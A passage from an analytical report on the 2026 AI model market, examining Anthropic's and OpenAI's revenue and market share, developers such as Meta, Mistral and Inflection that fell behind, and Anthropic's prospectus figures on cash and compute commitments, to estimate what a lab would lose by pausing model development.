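This estimate is rough. Lower prices also attract work, so the net cost of the cuts was probably below $600 million. SaaStr also treats Opus 5.5 as a reason for the August drop, but that model came out in September, when the biggest buyers' spending rose. The $1.44 billion benchmark is also arbitrary. If Anthropic had kept growing at its second-quarter rate, it would have earned about $28 billion, which would make the shortfall $11 billion.

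The price cuts should also count as an effect of competition. Anthropic cut Haiku's price to match a rival's and probably kept customers it would otherwise have lost. In that case, the cost of competition appears as a lower price per token rather than as lost customers.

### Why spending moved

The release of GPT-5.6 fits the timing better than the other proposed explanations. OpenAI's revenue had been sluggish but jumped in the quarter of the release, while Anthropic's growth slowed within about a month. But GPT-5.6 was a family of models at different prices. Developers may have liked the strongest version, Sol, or they may have wanted a good enough model for less money, and revenue totals don't distinguish between these reasons. Ramp found that mid-priced models drove the growth in volume, which suggests that price was a major factor.

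Anthropic's capacity shortages don't fully explain the shift, because they were already disrupting its service in the spring, when it was still gaining customers, and its revenue grew faster between May and July than afterward. But the shortages could have had a delayed effect. A firm might have opened an OpenAI account in May as a backup because Claude kept failing, which would have let it move half its work in a day when GPT-5.6 arrived. Its spending would then look like a response to GPT-5.6, even though it was ready to move only because of the shortages.

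The restrictions on Claude Fable 5 probably reduced Anthropic's growth more than its existing business. Export controls took the model offline for several weeks, and Anthropic told users it would keep their data for 30 days, which some companies' legal teams would not accept. The model was also expensive. Ramp measured Fable's uptake with daily records from the firms that use Ramp's token software. Kharazian says in *Cracks in the AI Thesis* that these firms are slightly more technical than Ramp's usual sample, so uptake elsewhere was probably lower still. But customers that couldn't or wouldn't use Fable could stay with Opus, which they were already using. They had a reason to switch to OpenAI only if they needed a stronger model than Opus and OpenAI offered one.

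Many buyers also want a second supplier. In September, 43.8% of firms on Ramp paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but only 55.9% paid for any AI. At least 28.5% must have paid both, which is about half of all AI buyers on Ramp. The wish for a second supplier builds up over months, so it can't explain why spending turned in July. But it helps explain how spending could turn so quickly, since about half the buyers already had accounts with both companies and could easily move work between them.

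Monthly totals can't show how much each of these causes contributed to the shift, because within about eight weeks GPT-5.6 came out, both labs cut prices, Fable 5 struggled and many engineers went on holiday. Records of individual firms could help separate the causes. If firms that had never used Fable moved as much spending as those that had, that would suggest its restrictions mattered little. If the shift was largest among firms whose requests to Claude had failed in the spring, that would point to limited capacity as a cause. Ramp has some of the data needed for the first comparison, and Anthropic could make both.

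How much revenue a lab would lose by pausing depends heavily on why customers switch. A lab that loses work because it lacks computing capacity can win it back by adding more, but a pause would increase losses caused by a rival's better or cheaper model. The events of 2026 are a mild test of a pause's effect, because Anthropic kept releasing new models and cutting prices throughout.

### Why the share figures disagree

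Figures available by autumn 2026 put Anthropic well ahead of OpenAI, level with it or far behind. Most of them can be correct at once because they measure different things.

| Source and date | What it counts | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, January | Spending on models by 100 very large companies | no figure | about 56% |
| Marshall, August | Firms' main platform for running agents | 11% | 33% |
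| Menlo Ventures, September | US business spending on APIs | 55% | 31% |
| OpenRouter, September | Spending on the two labs through a router | about half | about half |
| SaaStr, late October | Token spending on Ramp | 60.5% | no figure |
| Kharazian, October | Firms on Ramp that pay the lab anything | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| Company revenue, third quarter | All products, including consumers' subscriptions | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |

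The two labs look closer when measured by number of customer firms than by dollars spent. Ramp counts a firm that buys one $20 subscription the same as one that spends $1 million a month, and Anthropic has more of the heavy spenders. Token counts can be even more misleading. In April, CodeSOTA (2026) put Anthropic at 12.3% of the tokens used on the nine largest developers' models on OpenRouter, but at 45.8% of the dollars. CodeSOTA estimated the dollars by multiplying each developer's tokens by its average price, so the 45.8% is approximate, but the gap is far too wide to be explained by the method.

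The results also depend on the kind of company surveyed. OpenAI does best in the two surveys that lean towards established firms outside the technology industry. Andreessen Horowitz's survey also dates from January, before most of Anthropic's rise. Marshall's figures cover the 162 firms that named a main platform for agents, and a company can run its agents on OpenAI's platform and still spend more on Claude for other work.

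Three of the dollar figures agree quite well. Anthropic had 64% of the two labs' combined API spending in Menlo's survey and 63% of their combined revenue in the third quarter. On Ramp, it had 60.5% of token spending across all model developers, so its share of the two labs' total was higher. Anthropic probably had a little under two-thirds of the two labs' combined business in the autumn. It may have had more, because only a little over half of OpenAI's revenue came from business customers, with much of the rest coming from consumers.

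If the whole market had split as evenly as OpenRouter's customers did, OpenAI would have been earning as much as Anthropic by September, but its revenue for the quarter was $7 billion lower than Anthropic's. YipitData (2026), which tracks spending data for investors, describes OpenRouter's customers as price-sensitive and says they shifted to cheaper models much faster than other buyers. OpenRouter's customers also pay as they go, whereas many large companies have year-long contracts with a lab.

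That last difference could make OpenRouter an early sign of what larger customers will do. A company that signed a year-long deal with Anthropic in April 2026, when prices were near their highest, may have little reason to move its work before April 2027. Average prices have already fallen by more than half since it signed. When the deal ends, the company may leave, or it may stay and insist on paying much less. Neither outcome would show up in Anthropic's 2026 revenue.

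## Developers that fell behind or were cut off from customers

No leading lab has stopped improving its models by choice, so the nearest evidence comes from developers that fell behind while trying to keep up, or that left the race for other reasons. Most kept growing, but investors or another business covered much of their costs. The experience of customers who suddenly lost access to a model that was as good as ever also gives some idea of how fast a business can replace a model when it has to.

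### OpenAI from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% to about a quarter in two years in Menlo's surveys. Some of the drop came from customers switching models. According to Menlo's 2024 report, quoted in Willison (2024), some firms moved from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when Sonnet became the best model available. But OpenAI kept releasing new models throughout this period and was never far behind. In some kinds of work, such as coding, it lagged by months.

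OpenAI's revenue grew about tenfold over the same period. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, puts annualised revenue at $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026). Leaked accounts show lower full-year revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025, according to Garfinkle (2026) in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*. The annualised figures are higher because sales were rising fast during each year.

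Market growth can account for a rise of that size. Menlo Ventures estimates that business spending on deploying AI grew about 19-fold, from $1.7 billion in 2023 to $33 billion in 2025. A supplier whose share of that market halved would still earn nearly ten times as much as in 2023. The close match with OpenAI's growth is partly luck, because Menlo's shares exclude ChatGPT's consumer subscriptions, which brought in a large part of OpenAI's revenue.

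In 2025, OpenAI's revenue covered 38% of its $34 billion in costs, up from 30% the year before. Investors funded most of the rest. Quartz (2026) reported that the company held just over $50 billion in assets at the end of 2025, including about $25 billion in cash, and then closed a $122 billion funding round. Without new funding, that cash would have covered about 14 months of operating losses at the 2025 rate.

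Friar describes a cycle in which computing leads to better models, better models bring in customers, and revenue from those customers pays for more computing. According to the leaked figures, revenue paid for less than half of OpenAI's computing. Revenue was therefore not the company's main source of funding in these years, although investors presumably kept paying because it was growing so fast.

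She also notes that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, almost exactly as fast as its revenue, and says more capacity would have brought in customers faster. If she is right, OpenAI was selling nearly all it could supply, so losing market share cost it little revenue. A computing shortage would protect any lab that fell behind, because a rival that is also short of capacity can't take on all of its customers. But OpenAI was raising money to buy computing when she wrote this, and the figures would look the same if it had bought capacity to keep up with demand.

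### Meta after Llama 4

Meta was behind for longer. Llama 4 was poorly received when it came out in April 2025, and the first models of Meta's next family, Muse Spark, arrived a year later. Muse Wonder followed in October 2026. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "our first frontier model" on the *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). By his account, Meta reached the frontier about 18 months after Llama 4, but the claim that Muse Wonder matches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models relies on Meta's own tests.

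Falling behind cost Meta almost no revenue from models, because it had been giving Llama away. Advertising brings in at least 98% of its $201 billion in yearly revenue, according to *What Muse Wonder and frontier AI means for Meta* (Nusca, 2026). That leaves at most about $4 billion from everything else, compared with capital spending of $145 billion. Meta could also afford to try to catch up, and in 2025 it spent $14 billion to bring in Alexandr Wang and his team from the data company Scale AI (*Meta Facing Pressure to Show It Can Monetize AI Creations*, PYMNTS, 2026).

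Meta was also in no hurry to sell what it had built. By early June 2026 it had postponed the public API for Muse Spark several times, according to *Meta's delayed Muse Spark API raises questions over AI monetization strategy* (Chen, 2026). A lab that depended on API sales could hardly have done that. Zuckerberg has told investors that the Muse personal agent is expensive to run, but that Meta's core business is strong enough for the company to expand the agent before it becomes profitable.

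Meta's older, weaker models seem to have held down use of its AI assistant. Zuckerberg said that use per person had more than doubled since April, when the assistant began to get the new models, though other changes to the product may explain some of the increase.

A better model also isn't enough to bring business customers back. Patience pointed out in October that Meta had no cloud business or enterprise sales force to sell Muse Wonder. Meta had started an enterprise platform only weeks earlier and hired CJ Desai to run it (Meta, 2026). A lab that paused would be better placed than Meta because it would still have its sales staff and most of its accounts. Meta's sales over the next year should give some idea of how willing businesses are to buy from a developer that has been away from the frontier.

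### Google's smaller share of a larger market

Google's share of business API spending fell from 21% to 9% by Menlo's estimates, although it kept releasing models. Besides the change in Menlo's measure, a likely reason is that spending grew fastest on work done by AI agents, where other labs were strong. Menlo estimates that spending on the labs' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. On OpenRouter, agents' use of models tripled in the week after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and overtook people's use in February, after further releases from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google could have lost share mainly because it won little of this new work, though that is an inference from where spending grew.

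Google can also earn money from customers who prefer a rival's model, which a lab that sells only its own models cannot do. Google's new Gemini agent picks a model for each job based on quality and cost, currently choosing between Gemini and Claude. Patience argues that this lets Google compete to supply the agent without first having the best model, and that whichever company chooses the model for the customer owns the customer relationship.

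The case is most useful as a baseline for judging the effect of a pause. Google lost more than half its share in a year despite regular releases and plenty of money, so a lab that paused would probably lose some share that it would have lost anyway. Google also recovered quickly, at least among router customers, but only after it released a new model, Gemini 4 Neon. Those customers were soon spending more on Google's models than on Anthropic's.

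### Selling from behind the frontier

Mistral, based in Paris, has built a growing business on models that are well behind the best. On some benchmarks, its Large 3, released in December 2025, performs close to the level OpenAI's models had reached a year and a half earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*). Mistral says most business work doesn't need the strongest model.

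Mistral AI largely sells customers control over how they use its models. According to Sacra, its sales effort centres on regulated industries, which run the models on their own machines or in a private cloud. Mistral also lets customers choose the region where it processes their data, and guarantees levels of service. In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement to run Mistral's models on national infrastructure, TIME (2026) reported. A buyer with such requirements can choose only among suppliers that meet them, so it may have no interest in a better model from California.

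Mistral's contracts also help it keep customers. Its chief revenue officer, Marjorie Janiewicz, told Nolan that most customers are on large deals lasting several years. Mistral has its own engineers work inside customers' systems, which makes it more like a consultancy than a seller of tokens.

Mistral's annualised revenue rose from $20 million to more than $400 million in the year to February 2026, according to Financial Times figures reported by The Decoder. Its revenue for 2025 was $200 million, according to daily.dev's *How France's Mistral Built A $14 Billion AI Empire*. In April, Mistral forecast revenue of $80 million a month by the end of 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round*). That would be $960 million a year, about 2.4 times the February rate.

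Mistral is probably losing share even if it meets that forecast. Menlo estimates 5.4-fold growth in business spending on deploying AI over roughly the same period, and $960 million is only about 1.4% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

Investors pay for much of Mistral's growth too. In September it raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion, according to Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026), and it plans to spend the money on computing for training. The sum is more than three and a half times the yearly revenue it hopes to reach by December.

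Cohere, based in Toronto, has taken a similar path. It sells what it calls "sovereign AI", which regulated industries and governments can keep under their own control, and offers to install its models on customers' own premises (Cohere, 2026). In September it agreed to merge with the German developer Aleph Alpha in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). In October it set out to raise C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion, with Canada, Nvidia and the German retailer Schwarz Group among its backers, according to *‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026). These sums reflect investors' hopes and governments' desire for a supplier outside the United States, so they are poor evidence of what customers pay.

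The market left for developers behind the frontier looks small compared with what the leaders earn. According to Menlo, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 95% of US businesses' API spending in September 2026, up from 88% in late 2025. The share held by all other developers, including Meta, Mistral, Cohere and the Chinese developers, fell from 12% to 5%. If API spending grew 5.4-fold, their combined revenue from it still more than doubled. Menlo's survey misses Mistral's European customers, who provide about 60% of Mistral's revenue, and may miss some private installations. Even so, a leading lab that relied on this kind of business would have to become much smaller.

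### Inflection AI, which left the race

Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and trained its own large models for a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models. The remaining company stopped competing at the frontier and turned to selling AI to businesses.

Inflection had little revenue to lose, so losing customers didn't cause its staff to leave. It had money and a recent model, but its business couldn't pay for the next several models, and a richer company could offer its researchers more computing power. A lab with tens of billions of dollars in revenue is in a very different position, but it too could lose staff before it runs out of money, as Inflection did.

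### When customers lose a model overnight

In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. OpenAI was reported to be buying Windsurf, which makes coding software, and Anthropic didn't want to supply a rival. Windsurf kept running and bought some Claude capacity from other companies that host the model, let users connect their own Anthropic accounts, and promoted Google's Gemini at a discount. Anthropic restored Windsurf's access in July, after Cognition, not OpenAI, had bought the company.

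Windsurf found a partial replacement within days because its product already let each programmer choose among several models. It still went to some trouble to keep Claude available, which suggests its users didn't consider the other models its equal.

The Pentagon's switch away from Claude was slower. In early 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use of the model, the US government designated the company a supply-chain risk and allowed up to six months to phase Claude out. Officials evidently thought that replacing a model inside sensitive systems could take months. The six-month limit is only a rough guide to how long replacement takes, because agencies don't always need all the time they are given and Anthropic's legal challenge gave them a reason to wait.

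The customers in both cases had to leave, whatever they thought of the model. When a lab stops improving, its customers can choose when to leave, test a replacement first and move one task at a time. Forced switching therefore shows how fast customers can switch, and most would probably do it more slowly if they had the choice. There are no good public figures for what the replacements cost.

The export controls that took Anthropic's newest models offline in summer 2026 more closely resemble a slowdown. Nolan reports that the US Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Mythos for two weeks in June. Customers could keep using Opus, much as they could if a lab finished a stronger model and held it back for testing.

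Anthropic's revenue kept rising fast through this period despite a few weeks without its best models, though it might have risen faster with them on sale. Few customers can have come to depend on models that were so new and expensive. The interruption was also too short for many to switch. Most of the swaps in VentureBeat's survey took at least a few weeks, so a careful buyer that began on the first day might not have finished before Mythos returned.

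The episode had a longer-lasting effect on how customers build their systems. Nolan writes that it sped up a move towards software that lets a company swap one model for another, because relying on a single model feels riskier once a government has switched it off. Such software makes every later switch easier, including a switch away from a lab that has fallen behind.

The episode doesn't seem to have sent many customers to Mistral, even though its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had been warning of this danger. Nolan put Mistral's large business customers at more than 100 in August, and the company reported more than 125 in September. Investors responded more strongly than buyers, nearly doubling Mistral's valuation in the September funding round.

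### How a deliberate slowdown would differ

| Case | How far behind | What paid the bills | Difference from a lab that stops by choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023–2025 | Months, in some kinds of work | Investors and customers | It kept releasing better models and had a large consumer business |
| Meta, 2025–2026 | About 18 months to reach the frontier | Advertising | It had almost no model revenue to lose |
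| Google, 2026 | Little or no lag | Advertising and other businesses | It never stopped releasing models |
| Mistral, 2026 | About 18 months on some tests | Investors and long contracts | It never had a leading lab's costs |
| Inflection AI, 2024 | Gave up frontier work | Investors, then Microsoft | It had little revenue |

Growing revenue is the most common outcome here, but it may overstate how well developers in this position usually do. OpenAI's growth depended on a market that was expanding extremely fast. The list also overrepresents developers that survived, because a small lab that runs out of money tends to get less press coverage than one that raises €3 billion.

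A leading lab that stopped improving its models would have trouble copying Mistral's position. Mistral's costs grew from almost nothing alongside its revenue, and its customers chose it knowing that its models weren't the best. The leading lab would start with customers who had paid for the best models, and with computing contracts sized for a much larger business. It could still sell private installations and long service contracts, and its models would be better than Mistral's for at least the first year. But an American lab would have more trouble than Mistral winning the European governments that want a supplier whose service the US government can't cut off.

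All of these developers except Inflection were also still trying to improve their models. OpenAI's customers could expect its next model to close the gap, and investors covered most of its losses on the same expectation. Meta's shareholders were funding its attempt to return to the frontier. A lab that paused for six months and said when it would start again could perhaps keep that support. A lab that stopped without a restart date would have to persuade investors to pay for a business whose product was becoming outdated. Inflection's experience suggests it might first have to persuade its researchers to stay.

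## What Anthropic's accounts show about its revenue and obligations

Anthropic depends on selling models far more than Google or Meta does, so its accounts are the best public guide to what a leading lab would lose if it stopped improving its models. The main documents are its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, and *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which added unaudited third-quarter results a week later.

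### Revenue from recent models

In *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, Azhar (2026) interprets the filing as showing that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models six months old or less. At first sight, this looks like the share of revenue a lab would lose if it stopped releasing models.

The figure is plausible, but revenue growth alone could produce it. Anthropic's revenue was about $2.0 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Even if every customer had kept its old spending on its old model and only the additional spending had gone to models released in between, the new models would have brought in 82% of second-quarter revenue.

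Many customers also upgrade, and Anthropic has replaced its Opus model several times since late 2025. If a law firm that spends $100,000 a month on Opus 4.8 moves to Opus 5 when it comes out, all of that spending counts as revenue from a new model, although Anthropic earns the same amount as before. Without Opus 5, the firm would probably have kept paying for Opus 4.8 until a rival's model was enough better to justify switching.

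Estimating the revenue at risk requires knowing how much of the spending on each new model pays for work that an older Claude model could have done. That spending would probably last for some months after a lab stopped releasing new models. Without the new model, the lab would never have received the spending on work that only that model can do. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes its growth over the past year to model and product releases that expanded usage and adoption. The accounts therefore support the claim that new models drive growth, but they provide much less evidence of how fast existing revenue would fall without them.

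### Why net revenue retention is 900%

Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. At that rate, customers who together paid $1 million a year earlier were paying about $9 million. PitchBook (2026) had estimated retention of 140% to 170% before the filing.

A figure this high is weak evidence of customer loyalty. Suppose ten customers each paid Anthropic $100,000 last year. Four have since left, and the other six now pay $1.5 million each. Revenue retention is 900%, even though 40% of the customers left.

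Customers who stay may also be giving rivals a growing share of their spending, which does not show up in net revenue retention when their total spending rises fast enough. Gross revenue retention would be a better guide to how many customers leave because it ignores increases in customers' spending.

The 900% retention figure is more useful for working out where revenue comes from. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over the year. If the retention figure covers customers of all sizes, almost three-quarters of revenue now comes from customers Anthropic had a year ago, but eight of every nine dollars they pay is spending they have added since then.

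Much of this spending probably pays for recent projects, where customers have had less time to develop the tuned instructions and tests that make a model hard to replace. An old customer whose bill has grown ninefold may therefore be able to leave Anthropic almost as easily as a new one.

### A few thousand customers pay most of the bill

More than 11,900 customers each paid at least $100,000 over the 12 months to September. Together they paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, an average of $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers paid the rest, about $230 each on average, so most of them are presumably individual subscribers.

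The number of very large customers, who in theory would be the first to leave, has grown quickly. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that Anthropic had 500 customers spending more than $1 million a year in February 2026 and over 1,000 by early April. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the filing, refers to "1,900 big spenders", which is probably the same measure a few months later.

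No single customer accounted for more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but the five largest together accounted for about 25%. Their share was 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half. Their spending still rose, from an average of $2.4 billion a quarter in the first half to roughly $3.6 billion in the third quarter. At the third-quarter share, losing an average customer among the five would cost Anthropic about 4% of its revenue.

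It is unclear how much revenue comes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which resell Claude on their own platforms. If Anthropic counts a cloud provider as one customer, some of its top five customers could represent thousands of businesses, which would be unlikely to leave together. This may be why PitchBook suggested judging retention without Google and Amazon.

Customers can also leave for reasons other than model quality. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, a competing product. A lab whose models had stalled would be tempted to sell more finished products like Claude for Legal, which could drive away the software companies that buy its models.

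Anthropic may also turn some revenue away. It estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months.

### How much revenue is under contract

Committed-spend contracts protect less of Anthropic's revenue than their popularity among large companies suggests. Customers can often reduce their use or end their contracts with limited or no notice, according to the prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Usage-based sales made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months, and subscriptions made up the other 21%.

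At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion in remaining performance obligations, meaning contracted revenue that the company hasn't yet recorded. This equals less than 11 weeks of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and some of it may not arrive for years.

Anthropic has been trying to change this by offering lower token prices to companies that sign non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. So far, contracted revenue has grown more slowly than sales. It was equal to 93% of a quarter's sales in June and 81% in September.

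Price cuts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. That sum includes "contractual discounts", according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), so Anthropic probably gave up part of it to get customers to commit.

Kahn reports that the prospectus treats price competition as a separate risk, warning that Anthropic may have to cut token prices and so earn less revenue for each dollar it spends on computing. It also says the company expects growth to slow over time and vary between periods. The claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI goes further than these warnings, because it implies that ordinary model releases won't be enough.

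According to Sacra, the filing warns investors that stronger safeguards can limit where Anthropic deploys its models or delay their release, though Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down how much the company would give up for safety.

### Computing costs far more than staff

Computing is by far Anthropic's largest cost. The breakdown below combines figures from Sacra and EconoTimes, assuming that the computing figure includes no stock-based pay.

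| Third quarter of 2026, unaudited | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.96 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 9.86 |
| Stock-based pay and non-cash charitable charges | 3.03 |
| Everything else, including salaries | 4.63 |
| Operating result | −0.57 |

The cash cost of staff can't be more than the $4.63 billion, which also covers expenses such as marketing and offices. That total is less than half the computing bill, so a lab with falling revenue could keep its staff for a long time if it were free to stop paying for computing.

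The split in spending between training models and serving customers is harder to establish. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and another $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. But Sacra's figures imply a total computing bill of only $8.9 billion for those six months, so the $9.7 billion probably includes researchers' pay.

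If the $2.4 billion is all computing, serving customers made up about 27% of the computing bill, and research, training and Anthropic's own use of Claude made up the rest. Serving cost 15 cents for each dollar of revenue. On those figures, Anthropic could cut its prices by 80% and still cover the cost of answering the same requests, though it would have almost nothing left for staff or research.

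That would give a stalled lab a lot of room to cut prices. But the estimate is generous, because the first half included months when prices were near their peak, and the $2.4 billion may not cover everything customers use.

Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion, but operating expenses rose by $6.9 billion. The company mainly blamed computing capacity it had bought at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. It also cited about $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations.

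Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the quarter, about half its computing bill. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, presents this spending as central to the loss. Short-term capacity is more expensive than long-term capacity, but it should be easier to drop if demand falls. As Anthropic replaces it with long-term capacity, its costs per unit should fall, but it will be less able to cut spending in a bad year.

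Without the stock-based pay and charitable charges, Anthropic made a profit of $2.46 billion, or 15% of revenue. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over the first nine months. The net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter came mostly from an accounting rule. Investors held notes that could convert into shares, and when the company's valuation rose, it had to record the increase in the notes' value as an expense, although it paid out no cash.

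### The cash and the payments ahead

At the end of September, Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, for a total of about $132 billion. It could also borrow $14.8 billion under a credit line, but lenders often attach conditions to such lines, so this may be the least dependable source of funds in a crisis. These figures exclude any money Anthropic raised in its November listing.

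New shareholders can't easily outvote a decision to slow down. According to the prospectus, the founders' company gets a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. But shareholders who disliked a slowdown could sell their shares, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise more money.

Anthropic's commitments are much larger than its cash. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) pointed out in the financial newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that estimates in October ranged widely because the first filing left its table of contractual obligations blank. Kahn counted at least $475 billion in cloud purchases and as much as $750 billion with leased chips, while others estimated about $800 billion. The November amendment gave a total of $895.4 billion. Much of the apparent increase within a week may come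 from a fuller count, since the new total includes leases that haven't started and deals signed after September.

| Period | Payments due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $448 billion | $30 billion |

This total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed dollar commitment. Anthropic expects to pay this amount as suppliers deliver the capacity.

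If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, it would total about $68 billion over the next year, slightly less than the payments due in that time, even before salaries. From late 2027, the payments would average 1.7 times that revenue. Anthropic has therefore made commitments that suit a much larger business, and it would have trouble meeting them if its revenue did not grow. Its prospectus says that to generate the cash for these commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

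Cape Fear Advisors projects that Anthropic's revenue next year will be about $82 billion if the third quarter's slowdown continues, and $193 billion at the slowest of the eight growth rates it measured from the filing. Next year's payments of $69.8 billion would take 85% of revenue in the first case and 36% in the second. Cape Fear thinks six quarters of data are too few to tell which is more likely, which seems right. Sacra estimates that revenue was already running at $80 billion a year by the end of October, so the lower projection would mean almost no growth from there.

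### Which contracts can end early

Some of Anthropic's long-term contracts have minimum-purchase or "take-or-pay" terms, which oblige it to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it. Under such a contract, a lab that stopped training would save electricity and some engineering work but would still owe the supplier.

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is less firm, because it belongs to arrangements that someone has a right to end or that start only if certain conditions are met. Some of the conditions concern the supplier, such as whether it can get financing, buildings or permits, so Anthropic can't choose to avoid the whole sum. Avoiding it would also do little to reduce Anthropic's obligations in the first year, since only $4.3 billion of it falls before October 2027, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

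The main commitments Anthropic can end early are two agreements to rent computing capacity from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites SpaceX's prospectus, which describes a contract for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. The two agreements together will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. That is about $37 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic's entire computing bill at the third-quarter rate.

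Anthropic can first give notice to end its two agreements with SpaceX in January 2027 for one and March for the other, so they could end by early April and the end of May, respectively. If Anthropic decided in December 2026 to stop training, it would still be paying SpaceX for several months.

It is also unclear how much this exit would reduce the $69.8 billion due by September. Cape Fear Advisors attributes $45.8 billion of that to longer-term commitments. Subtracting those and the $4.3 billion of conditional payments leaves about $20 billion for everything else, which is too little to cover a full year of SpaceX's capacity at the full price.

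The total may therefore include only what Anthropic owes before the earliest possible exit, or it may be based on the capacity arriving slowly. If it includes only the minimum, leaving early would not reduce the $69.8 billion, and staying the whole year would increase it.

SpaceX can also give notice, and Musk's AI company sells models that compete with Claude. Cape Fear Advisors notes that SpaceX could withdraw its capacity before the data centres meant to replace it are ready. A growing lab would then have to turn customers away or pay more for capacity elsewhere, while a lab that had stopped training and was losing customers would welcome the saving.

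### OpenAI's finances are harder to judge

Much less information is available about OpenAI. Its leaked accounts for 2025 imply an operating loss of about $21 billion on revenue of $13 billion. Sacra's figures put Anthropic's operating loss at $1.3 billion on revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The periods differ, and OpenAI has grown considerably since 2025, but revenue alone can't show whether its loss has narrowed.

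OpenAI also sells to companies that worry about their AI bills. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called that concern "the most fair criticism of AI so far", Axios reported in June. OpenAI raised $122 billion early in the year, at a valuation of $852 billion according to Your AI Reference (2026). That money would cover nearly six years of losses at the 2025 rate, but OpenAI can't expect its losses to stay the same while it is still buying computing.

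Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, mention a report that OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027. Until OpenAI publishes a prospectus, outsiders can't break down its compute commitments by year, as they can with Anthropic's. Based on its third-quarter results, Anthropic would begin a pause close to break-even. OpenAI would probably begin one at a loss, though its 2025 accounts are too old to show how large that loss would be.

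## How long the money would last if a lab stopped improving its models

A lab that has stopped improving its models can operate until its revenue and cash no longer cover its bills. Anthropic has published enough figures to estimate roughly when that would happen. The illustrative projection below shows its finances quarter by quarter if it stopped improving its models on October 1, 2026.

### The projection and its terms

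Revenue next quarter = revenue this quarter × (1 − share of spending that leaves) × (1 + growth in use by those who stay) × (1 − price cut).

**The share of spending that leaves** is the share that customers move to a rival, whether or not they close their accounts. In Menlo Ventures' 2025 survey, 11% of firms had switched vendors over a year, or about 3% a quarter. Those firms' suppliers were still releasing new models, so a stalled lab should expect to lose more. Menlo estimates that Google's share of business API spending fell from 21% to 9% in a year, a relative decline of about 19% a quarter. That rate is probably too high to use here, because Google's share fell mostly because it missed out on new spending.

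**Growth in use by those who stay.** Anthropic's net revenue retention of about 900%, which Rijo reports from the amended prospectus, is equivalent to 73% growth a quarter, even after departures and price cuts. Much of that growth came from new models, so a stalled lab couldn't expect it. The summer of 2026 is a better guide, because Anthropic's models had by then, in Mowshowitz's view, slipped in practical quality relative to its rivals'. He also notes that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. SaaStr estimates that revenue still grew by 3% to 4% a month in August and September, or about 10% a quarter. Some of that growth came from new customers, whom the formula leaves out.

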